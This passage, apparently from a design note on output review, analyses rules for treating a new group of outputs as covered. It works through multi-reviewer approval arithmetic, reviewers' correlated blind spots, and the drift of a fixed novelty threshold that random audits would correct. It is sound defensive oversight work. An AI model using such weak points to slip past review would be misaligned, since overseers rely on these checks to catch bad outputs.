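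A safer rule is to treat a new group as covered only if several reviewers independently approve cases from it and none rejects one. If five reviewers each notice 44% of bad outputs, at least one of them would reject a case in 94% of bad groups, which would keep those groups in the queue. The rule also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, 41% of harmless groups would stay in the queue until a specialist cleared them. These figures assume that reviewers make independent mistakes, which they won't if they all see the same incomplete log.

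A fixed threshold flags fewer inputs as the checked set grows, even if some of the new verdicts are wrong, because each added case can only reduce the distance from new inputs to their nearest checked case. The team should therefore recalibrate the threshold regularly, using random audit cases kept out of the checked set. Cases that the score flagged would make the threshold too high because they were selected for being unusual. Random audits should also include groups that have recently become covered, since a wrong approval there would otherwise go unnoticed.
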